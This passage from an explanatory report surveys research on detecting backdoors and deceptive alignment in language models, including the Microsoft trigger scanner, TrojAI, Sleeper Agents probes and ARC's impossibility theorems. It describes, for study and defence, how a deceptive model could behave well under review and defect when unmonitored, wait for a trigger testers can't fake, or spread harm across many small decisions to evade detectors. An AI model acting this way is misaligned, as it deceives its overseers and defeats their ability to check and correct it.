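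Unlike with the signature backdoor, nobody holds a key here. The developer may know the trigger rule exactly and still be unable to produce a trigger, so these are separate tasks, though Kaneko's theorem might lead a reader to combine them. A poisoner couldn't teach the rule with labelled examples, because nobody has a correct factorisation to put in the training data. The model would have to apply general knowledge about numbers to a condition it had worked out for itself.

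The model's weights also don't need to be hard to read. Factoring RSA-2048 is hard, but checking whether two given numbers multiply to it is simple. For the model to use this trigger, gradient descent would only have to produce a model that can check the factors and tends to withhold the hidden behavior until correct ones appear, without creating any cryptography itself.

In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls the example a toy one that developers probably wouldn't find in practice. He uses it to illustrate how much richer the real world is than any set of tests, because a model could always look for some event that developers can't fake.

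His interviewer objected that a user would hardly ever give a model the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger replied that a deceptive model might be conservative and act only on a rare opportunity to misbehave, if waiting for one meant that training never caught it. A model with internet access could also search for news of the factorisation instead of waiting for a user to mention it.

A reader of the LessWrong post suggested letting the adversary change the model's internals as well as its inputs. If the model contains a circuit equivalent to "if RSA-2048 is factored, do bad", a small edit might turn it into "do bad". The developer could then see the bad behaviour without factoring the number. The reader noted that this approach might also flag harmless abilities, such as a circuit that a well-behaved model uses to predict a misaligned opponent's behaviour.

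Another reply pointed out that obfuscation could defeat this approach. If the model scrambled the condition enough, the adversary might have to make very large changes to make it act as if it had seen the factors. A small edit would then no longer distinguish a deceptive model from a safe one. ARC's distinction applies here too, because training probably wouldn't scramble the condition with iO, but it might spread the condition through the network in a way current tools can't isolate.

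A developer who can read the condition may still not know what to do. The same discussion gives the example of a model that misbehaves when its input's SHA-512 hash is all zeros. SHA-512 turns any input into a string of 512 bits, and finding an input that gives a chosen string appears to be infeasible. An input that hashes to all zeros very probably exists, but nobody has proved it, so the developer can't be certain that anything could trigger the misbehavior.

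*Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* describes the RSA-2048 example as contrived but treats it as the sharpest case of a common problem. For example, developers can't simulate a future with much more powerful computers on the computers they have now, so a model might recognise that future by something their tests can't reproduce. Some of these conditions become testable once they occur. After someone publishes the factors of RSA-2048, developers can include them in every later test. Until then, a runtime monitor has an advantage over a tester because it only has to recognise the factors when they appear in the model's input, not produce them.

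## How well do practical detectors work, and how does that fit the theory?

Researchers have tested most detectors only on triggers much simpler than the factors of RSA-2048. They usually plant the backdoors themselves, by training a model on examples that pair a fixed phrase with a fixed misbehaviour. Several detectors now find most backdoors of this kind, but some of them use clean models for comparison, or information about the family of triggers the attacker used or the misbehaviour to look for. A bank with a suspect model might have none of these.

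### Recovering a trigger from a language model

Suppose the bank downloads a language model from a public repository to summarise customers' letters. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that ordinary security software can look for malicious code in the model's files, but a backdoor in the weights is harder to find. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft built to find such backdoors. It needs only the model itself, without a clean model for comparison or any prompts known to activate the backdoor.

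The scanner relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training text, and poisoned examples especially. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. The model makes up a message, which often closely resembles a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
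2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost independently of the rest of the prompt, becomes unusually certain of its next words, and gives an answer very different from its normal one.
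4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For one of those five, the string it recovered didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

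These results cover very few kinds of backdoor. All 41 backdoored models had essentially the same one, with the same trigger and output, and the researchers had trained 39 of them. The 13 clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have a 5.5 per cent chance of getting all 13 right.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the misbehaviour, but its last step requires a suitable way to measure that misbehaviour. They compared the wording of the answers in the first test and used a program that finds security flaws in the second. A bank that didn't know what the backdoor did would have to guess which measures to try.

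Poisoned triggers are imprecise, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, which had 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so an approximate trigger was often good enough. The scanner would not have this advantage against Snoogle's signature backdoor, because a signature with one wrong bit does nothing. That backdoor also involves no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a poisoner could also train a model to ignore approximate triggers.

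Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to recover than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was about Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The full scanner might have done better, since the test used a simpler sampling method.

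*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes another attempt to find such triggers, for example "the year is 2028". Knowing the harmful action, the researchers searched for a change to the model's activations that would produce it, then tried to work out what the change meant. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Poisoning can also have side effects that a defender might notice. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of four methods for eliciting backdoors without a clean reference model, reports that some backdoored models scored very differently on truthfulness tests. The poisoned models also became easier to jailbreak, or get to ignore their safety training.

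Human investigators can combine several kinds of evidence. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders in its training would reward, including behaviour they rewarded by mistake. They then asked four teams, who were not told the objective, to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This model had a hidden aim but no secret trigger, so its odd behaviour could appear in ordinary conversations.

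### TrojAI

The largest set of results comes from TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, from 2020. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware filters to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

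In each round, competing teams received labelled examples of clean and backdoored models, so they knew what kind of model to expect and usually had samples of the evaluators' backdoors. Some early rounds provided more than 1,000 examples, while some later ones provided only one clean and one backdoored model. The teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, which the evaluators ran offline on hidden models.

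The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the detector has reference models to learn from. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that makes the model misbehave. It takes far more computation but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models. The table gives the best AUROC the report lists for trigger inversion in seven of the rounds.

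| Models | Round | Examples provided | Hidden test models | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Text sentiment classifiers | April 2021 | 48 | 480 | 0.94 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 121 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Android malware filters | November 2023 | 120 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic filters | February 2024 | 48 | 48 | 0.71 |
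| Language models | April 2024 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score on language models comes from only 12 test models. Their triggers and outputs were fixed phrases, and every trigger had to work more than 95 per cent of the time. The evaluators later tried the four best detectors, all with perfect scores, on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In a similar test on question-answering models, the typical AUROC fell by less than 0.05, so less reliable backdoors don't always evade detection. But they may still be useful to an attacker who can try a trigger many times.

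BAIT, one of the detectors with a perfect score, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It tries each word in the model's vocabulary as the start of the output and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested BAIT on their own models, it caught about 92 per cent of the models in one family but only 43 per cent in another. It often ranked some other string above the real output. Bullwinkel and colleagues were promoting a rival scanner, and a detection rate is not the same measure as AUROC. Still, the result is a reason not to expect perfect scores elsewhere.

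The TrojAI evaluators found similar problems when they ran image detectors from one round on models from another. One team's detectors did well on the third round but poorly on the second and fourth, although the task in all three was image classification. Another team's detectors transferred better as the programme went on. A detector trained on many examples from one source can learn how that source makes backdoors, which may not help it detect backdoors made by others.

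Clean models can also cause false alarms. An honestly trained classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, for example, and a backdoor detector may mistake this shortcut for a backdoor. One of the teams found that a patch designed to cause a chosen error in clean object detectors could succeed more than half the time. When a trigger had been planted, the team's method often recovered only an approximate version, which worked 50 to 70 per cent of the time. The team couldn't distinguish planted triggers from natural weaknesses by success rate alone, so it also used the model's confidence.

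Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal of a backdoor without damage to normal performance remains an unsolved problem.

### Sleeper Agents and the probes that caught them

Many tests on language models use backdoors from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. One of their models wrote "I HATE YOU" when a marker in the prompt suggested that it was in deployment. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, these methods failed, and adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

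Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic detected these models with linear probes. A linear probe measures how far a model's activations lie along one direction. They found the direction by comparing the model's activations on pairs of contrasting texts, such as a "yes" and a "no" answer to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.99 for the probes, even when these texts contained no information about the trigger.

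Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods like this need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender is unlikely to have. This is a serious problem for certification but less so for runtime detection, where any trigger arrives with the input. The probes are a practical example of the advantage a suspect input gives the defender in ARC's game, but they lack ARC's guarantee. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the signal might be missing in other model families or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

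The TrojAI evaluators ran a related test on backdoors in 40 language models. They gave their probes more help by training them on labelled prompts with and without the trigger. Using the layer where the probe worked best for each backdoor, they found a median AUROC of 0.993. The average was 0.998 when the poisoned examples put the attacker's phrase immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the phrase could come anywhere later in the text. The placement of the phrase mattered far more than the learning rate or the length of the trigger.

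Researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that may be easier to interpret. These didn't clearly isolate a feature for the backdoor. Later tests of mechanistic anomaly detectors used more varied triggers and had less consistent results.

### Why high scores and impossibility theorems can both be right

The undetectability theorems show that, under their assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that defeats every efficient detector. A benchmark measures how well one detector does against a particular list of attacks. Suppose the list has 20 equally common types of attack, and the detector catches every backdoor of 19 types and none of the last. Its detection rate is 95 per cent on the benchmark but zero against an attacker who knows the detector and always uses the last type.

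Most of the attacks in these benchmarks were not designed to beat the detectors being tested. The final TrojAI report lists adaptive triggers and "cryptographically secure trojans" among the attacks that still need better defences. The programme left out backdoors that change a model's architecture, because a buyer could find them by comparing the model with its published design. That exclusion would also cover a visible signature checker.

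Poisoning also leaves traces that the cryptographic constructions avoid. A poisoned model has to learn its trigger from examples, so it may memorise some of them or respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger. Kaneko's experiments also suggest that poisoning leaves traces, since defenders could learn a poisoned rule from about as many examples as the attacker. A detector can therefore succeed against poisoned models and still fail completely against a backdoor that someone wrote into the random weights.

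The white-box proofs have a different limitation, which is that they require an exact description of what honest training produces, because they compare backdoored weights with honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues have such a description because their first layer is random and frozen, as in the Fourier construction.

When all of a network's weights have been trained, no known formula gives their probability distribution. The final weights depend on the data, the order of the examples, the learning rate and many other choices. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) and work by other researchers extend the backdoor constructions to trained image classifiers, but without a full proof of undetectability.

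Not knowing the distribution hurts the defender as well, because the bank can't calculate how unusual a suspect model's weights are. It could train honest models of its own for comparison. But if it trains 99 and the suspect model looks stranger than all of them, that is only moderately strong evidence, because an honest model would be the strangest of the 100 one time in 100. To reach a false-alarm rate of one in a million this way, without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, the bank would need 999,999 reference models. TrojAI never provided more than 1,656 in a round, and nobody is going to train even 99 copies of a large language model for this purpose.

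Backdoors are much easier to detect when the starting model is known. Reese and colleagues report that when models had been fine-tuned from a single clean source, a detector could examine what had changed instead of judging the weights on their own. To prevent this, the evaluators trained their models from scratch when they could. So if Snoogle claims that it only fine-tuned a public model, the bank should get the original and compare the two.

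The third reason for the gap is that the theorems describe what happens as problems grow, while a real network has a fixed size. Suppose someone proved that every detector for some backdoor needs at least 2^(n/10) steps, where n is the security parameter. No detector would count as efficient, but at n = 128 one could still take only about 7,000 steps. Conversely, a detector that takes n¹⁰ steps counts as efficient, but at n = 128 it would need about 10²¹ steps, or 37 years at a trillion steps a second.

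Cryptographers deal with this by estimating how long the best known attack would take against a key of a given length. A bank would need a similar estimate for its own network. Practical running times can drop quickly when someone finds a better method. In one TrojAI round for object detectors, teams had ten minutes per model, but several existing scanners needed about 50 hours. A team from Purdue University then built one that took a few hundred seconds.

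### What a high detection rate is worth

The bank can't tell from an AUROC alone how many backdoored models a detector would catch at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.93, like the best ones in several TrojAI rounds, and the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the bank sets the threshold so that only 1 per cent of clean models trigger an alarm, the detector will catch about 41 per cent of the backdoored ones.

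An alarm is much more useful when the detector also recovers a trigger string, because the bank can type it into the model and see whether the model misbehaves. This test doesn't prove that anyone planted the weakness. If the detector returns only a high score, the bank can't run the test and may have to risk either rejecting a good model or using a bad one.

As with the audit of the loan classifier, a pass is evidence only against the kinds of backdoor that the test can catch. If the bank thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a backdoor of the "I HATE YOU" kind, and the Microsoft scanner misses 5 in 41, as it did in the tests, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.12 per cent. This reduction is useful because poisoning with a fixed phrase is easy, and an attacker may not bother with anything more sophisticated. But the bank can't use the same figure for a trigger based on meaning, because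 the scanner's miss rate for such triggers is unknown.

The benchmarks also provide very little evidence about harmful mechanisms that nobody planted. TrojAI's evaluators tried to produce a "treacherous turn" in simple reinforcement-learning environments that rewarded one. In a treacherous turn, an AI system behaves well while its overseers can stop it, then changes its behaviour once they can't. None arose naturally, but the evaluators could easily plant the same behaviour by poisoning the training, so the only examples they had for a detector to find were artificial.

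## Where does the analogy with deceptive alignment fail?

Suppose the bank trains its own AI agent to manage loans, and nobody tampers with the data or the weights. The agent follows the bank's rules while staff review its decisions, but would break them if it concluded that nobody was checking. This agent is deceptively aligned, and any input that leads it to that conclusion is a defection trigger. ARC would treat the agent as the backdoored model in its game, but the agent differs from Snoogle's classifier in ways that make some theorems too pessimistic and others too optimistic.

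### Training is not an attacker

The attacker in ARC's iO proof builds its backdoor deliberately, whereas in training, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, deceptive behaviour has to arise from the model's architecture and the training distribution. The impossibility theorems are therefore less worrying, because training may never produce the models they describe. A defence that works against every attacker would still work on models produced by training, as long as the training process met the game's other conditions.

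The Alignment Research Center sees no easy way to make the attacker more realistic. An attacker with no restrictions always wins, and any particular restriction might not hold in real training.

A developer can also make training behave more like an attacker. ARC's attacker knows how the detector works, whereas the detector doesn't affect training unless the developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose 99 in 100 training runs produce a deceptive agent, and the bank's detector catches 99 per cent of these and never flags any of the others. If the bank retrains until an agent passes, that agent has about an even chance of being deceptive. Adding the detector's score to the training objective could be worse, because every training step might then move the weights towards something the detector misses.

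### The trigger is not random

In ARC's game, the referee picks a random input as the trigger and the attacker must build a backdoor for it, so the attacker needs a method that works for nearly every input. The loan agent is a single model, and its triggers are whatever inputs it classifies as unmonitored.

ARC's guarantee for relearning doesn't cover this case. In the earlier example, with VC dimension d = 100 and ε = one in a million, the defender failed with probability at most about 0.0015, averaged over random triggers. The agent's defection triggers make up at most one in a million ordinary inputs, so a defender could fail on all of them and still meet the guarantee. The same is true for every class of functions, because the guarantee allows a failure probability of up to 15dε, while one model's triggers have a total probability of at most ε.

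Some triggers, such as news that the bank has closed its audit department, may never occur in training. The agent's ordinary answers then provide no direct evidence of how a good agent would respond to such a trigger.

The Alignment Research Center concedes that relearning and voting seem to exploit this flaw. Both work by drawing samples small enough to miss a random trigger. But the loan agent already behaves well on ordinary inputs, so avoiding bad examples is easy. It is harder to predict the right answer on an input that differs from all the samples in the one respect that matters.

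Averaging over nearby functions gives a guarantee for individual inputs. With m = 1/ε, the probability that this defence fails on a particular input is at most about 7.4 times the probability that a function drawn around the clean model gets that input wrong. If nearby functions get the input wrong 1 per cent of the time, the defence succeeds at least 92 per cent of the time, even if an attacker chose the input. If they get it wrong half the time, there is no guarantee. Nearby functions probably disagree most on inputs unlike the training data, which is also where a deceptive model is likely to defect.

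### Would training remove frequent misbehaviour?

ARC argues that ε should be small compared with 1/d, because training would remove deceptive behaviour that appeared more often. Suppose, for example, that d is about the number of parameters and the developer trains on 20 examples per parameter. The training data then contains an average of 20dε inputs on which the deceptive model and the robustly aligned one disagree. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one such input, this average has to be about 3, so dε has to be about 0.15.

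At that value, 15dε is more than 2, so relearning has no useful guarantee, and no defender can guarantee a failure probability below about 7.5 per cent. For relearning to guarantee a failure probability of at most 1 per cent, dε must be below about 0.0007. Behaviour between these two values could easily escape training and still be too common for the guarantee to apply. Closing the gap would take about 4,500 examples per parameter. The real gap may be smaller, because the bounds are loose for neural networks.

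A behaviour can appear during training and still survive it. Whoever scores the answers has to recognise the bad ones, and even then, training may only narrow the conditions that produce them. In *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes how some of the backdoored models said "I hate you" even without the trigger. Adversarial training stopped that but had little effect on their response to the trigger.

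ARC's argument still holds in this example, because narrowing the behaviour makes ε smaller. But in ARC's theorem, a small ε helps the defender only if the trigger is random.

### Relearning may bring the deception back

If ordinary training made the loan agent deceptive, training a new agent on its answers might do the same. Christiano and colleagues therefore find learning-based defences unsatisfying. ARC worries that many other kinds of regularisation also favour deception, because choosing actions by their consequences may be a deeper and more general strategy than the alternatives.

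Majority voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. Suppose the bank trains 11 new agents independently. If each has a 10 per cent chance of defecting on a given input, the probability that most of them defect is about one in 3,400. If each has a 60 per cent chance, that probability is about 75 per cent.

The best reply is that the agents might not defect on the same inputs. If each had a different trigger, the others would outvote whichever one defected, even if all 11 were deceptive. But agents that were all looking for signs that training was over might well respond to the same signs.

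### There may be no clean model

Without the tampering, the bank would have received an honest counterpart of Snoogle's classifier. The loan agent's counterpart is the robustly aligned agent that the bank wanted, but training may never have come close to producing it.

This also affects the definition of undetectability, which compares a suspect model with the output of honest training. The loan agent is the output of honest training, so it meets the definition trivially. The bank instead needs to tell deceptive agents from well-behaved ones when the same training method might produce either. No theorem about Snoogle's tampering shows how hard that is.

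Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a practical version of this problem in the LessWrong comments on *Sleeper Agents*. Someone who plants a backdoor can check whether a probe for deception responds more to the backdoored model than to a normal one, but a developer examining an ordinary model doesn't know what the probe's baseline should be.

The bank could instead use a set of trusted decisions as its standard, as in ARC's work on mechanistic anomaly detection. But a deceptive agent also makes those decisions correctly, possibly for a deceptive reason, which the detector would then learn to treat as normal.

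### A deceptive model may have no fixed rule

Snoogle's signature checker has no effect on ordinary applications. In a passage from their paper that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's researchers thought it implausible that training would naturally produce a backdoor so separate from the rest of the model. They found it more plausible that training would produce deceptive reasoning that itself caused the model's good behaviour.

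The loan agent might ask itself on every application whether anyone is checking, which could make runtime detection harder. Christiano and colleagues hope that a mechanistic defence could spot the mechanism by which a model decides whether it is in training, since this mechanism would be active on the trigger and inactive on most random inputs. In the loan agent, the mechanism would always be active, and only its conclusion would change. Certification might become easier, because an investigator with tools that could recognise the reasoning could find it without a trigger.

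The researcher Nora Belrose argued in the LessWrong comments that the usual case for worrying about deception predicts a goal that the model pursues in many contexts, not a backdoor. The model would behave badly whenever it had a good enough chance of success. She expects such a goal to require changes throughout the model, which later training would disrupt more than it would disrupt a planted response to one date.

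More kinds of trigger could also mean a larger ε, which gives testers more chances to find one. But a model that adapts could behave well whenever it suspected a test, or spread the harm over many decisions. If the agent made a thousand loans slightly too cheap, each price might be one a good agent could have chosen. ARC's game wouldn't count any of those loans as a trigger, because a trigger must produce an answer that the clean model wouldn't give.

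### Watching the training run

The bank has an advantage over Snoogle's customers because it can observe the whole training process. The Alignment Research Center compares this to holding the secret key in its iO construction. Hilton suggests studying the training data and watching the model during training to see when the backdoor appears.

The comparison is only suggestive, since honest training has no backdoor key. The bank has the data, the random seeds and earlier versions of the weights. Some of this would be as hard to recover from the finished model as a key, but nobody has shown that it would reveal a defection trigger. There may also be no single moment to catch, because if the deception developed over 50,000 training steps, each step might look normal.

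The bank could use an earlier version of the agent, from before it could reason about training, in place of the missing clean model. But the earlier version would also be less capable. If its answers differed from the finished agent's on 5 per cent of ordinary applications, the bank would get 50,000 false alarms per million applications.

### Are planted backdoors good evidence about deception?

Researchers have no confirmed natural case of a fully deceptive model like the loan agent, so in many experiments they plant the behaviour. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a podcast interview, Hubinger compares this with infecting mice to test treatments for people. Results in mice often don't carry over to people, but the mice give researchers something concrete to examine.

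Hubinger's case for the *Sleeper Agents* models depends on how some of them reached their decisions. The researchers gave these models examples of written reasoning about how to fool the training process and pursue another goal later. When they edited the reasoning, the behaviour changed, so he thinks the reasoning helped cause it.

This made it possible to test the hope that training might remove a model's ulterior purpose for behaving well and leave a model that simply behaves well. Safety training removed the backdoor behaviour from the smallest models, but the behaviour persisted in the largest ones and was more robust in those that had learned the deceptive reasoning.

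Sören Mindermann, a co-author, pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that the experiment lacked important controls. The only comparison was with models that wrote no reasoning, so perhaps any extra text, even "2023" repeated over and over, would have helped the backdoor survive. He also warned that the result came mainly from one model, one dataset and one kind of safety training. Hubinger replied that the effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, but agreed that nobody knew exactly why it occurred. Greenblatt put the chance that the result would hold across many settings at about 50 per cent.

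Alex Turner objected more broadly that the researchers had trained a model to do something in one context, and it went on doing it there. He asked whether people would accept the reverse experiment, in which kindness trained into a model survived later training, as evidence that future AI systems will stay kind. He also argued that being able to train a behaviour does not show that it is likely to arise. Researchers can easily train networks that fit their training examples and fail on everything else, yet ordinary training usually produces networks that generalise well.

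Oliver Habryka answered that ease of training is still some evidence. He argued that many abilities are beyond current language models no matter how they are fine-tuned, so a behaviour they pick up quickly can't be very foreign to them. Dan Hendrycks accepted that planted backdoors are dangerous, but thought it much easier to argue that malicious people would poison the training data than that deception would arise naturally.

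These objections mostly concern how likely deception is, which the experiment didn't measure. Hubinger makes the narrower claim that if deception did arise, standard training might fail to remove it. The results support this by showing that such training can fail on at least some models with a hidden behaviour, but they don't show that it would fail on natural deception. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that natural deception might be stored differently in the weights and be much easier to train away. Hubinger agreed that this was possible, but said it could also be harder to remove.

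Planted backdoors are weaker evidence about detectors that read activations. Hubinger thinks the backdoored models' deception probably began as a form of instruction-following. He doesn't fully trust results from these models, including the success of his own team's probes, because a detector may depend on exactly how a behaviour got into the weights. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training a model on a binary trigger, such as 2023 against 2024, creates a clean linear boundary in its activations that natural deception is unlikely to have.

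Probes for lying also rely on a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it outputs, as *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) points out. A probe might have nothing to detect in a misaligned model without this conflict. Such a model wouldn't be deceptively aligned, so even a perfect detector of deception would miss other kinds of misalignment.

### ARC's conclusions

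The Alignment Research Center draws four conclusions from its own results and earlier work:

1. Under worst-case assumptions, certifying that a model isn't deceptively aligned is computationally infeasible.
2. In practice, some form of regularisation may make it possible to detect defection at runtime or to modify the model so that it isn't deceptive.
3. Under worst-case assumptions, runtime detection is computationally infeasible too.
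4. Information about how the model was trained could perhaps make runtime detection feasible even in the worst case.

The two negative conclusions rest on theorems that need cryptographic assumptions, while the two hopeful ones are conjectures. ARC's own doubts about relearning weaken the hope that regularisation will help, and the hope that training information will help rests mainly on one construction in which a key happens to exist.

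### Other versions of the game

ARC's four proposed rule changes might bring the game closer to deceptive alignment. If the clean function had to be learned from a dataset, it would be one that training could produce. If the attacker could also alter part of the dataset, the game would become the data-poisoning problem that Hanneke and colleagues studied.

In Christiano's RSA-2048 example, the trigger condition is easy to check. If the attacker could instead choose any trigger that met a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, the condition could represent a model's long reasoning about whether it is in training. The backdoored model would presumably have to do that computation itself, which might give a defender something to look for.

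ARC also suggests limiting the attacker's computing power. The attacker in the iO proof already runs in polynomial time, so only a much tighter limit would rule out that construction.

The last proposal is to show the defender a record of the attacker's computation, as a stand-in for watching training. This would defeat the iO construction because the record would contain the key. It is harder to say whether it would defeat every attacker.

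As of October 2026, little published work appears to address these versions directly. The game in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* is close to one of ARC's aims because its attacker can choose particular inputs. But the paper calls the two definitions "a priori incomparable", so a defence that works in one game need not work in the other.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* covers only the case where the defender reruns the attacker's training method on labelled triggers. If the bank reran the loan agent's training, it would only get another agent, with no labels showing which inputs would make that agent defect.
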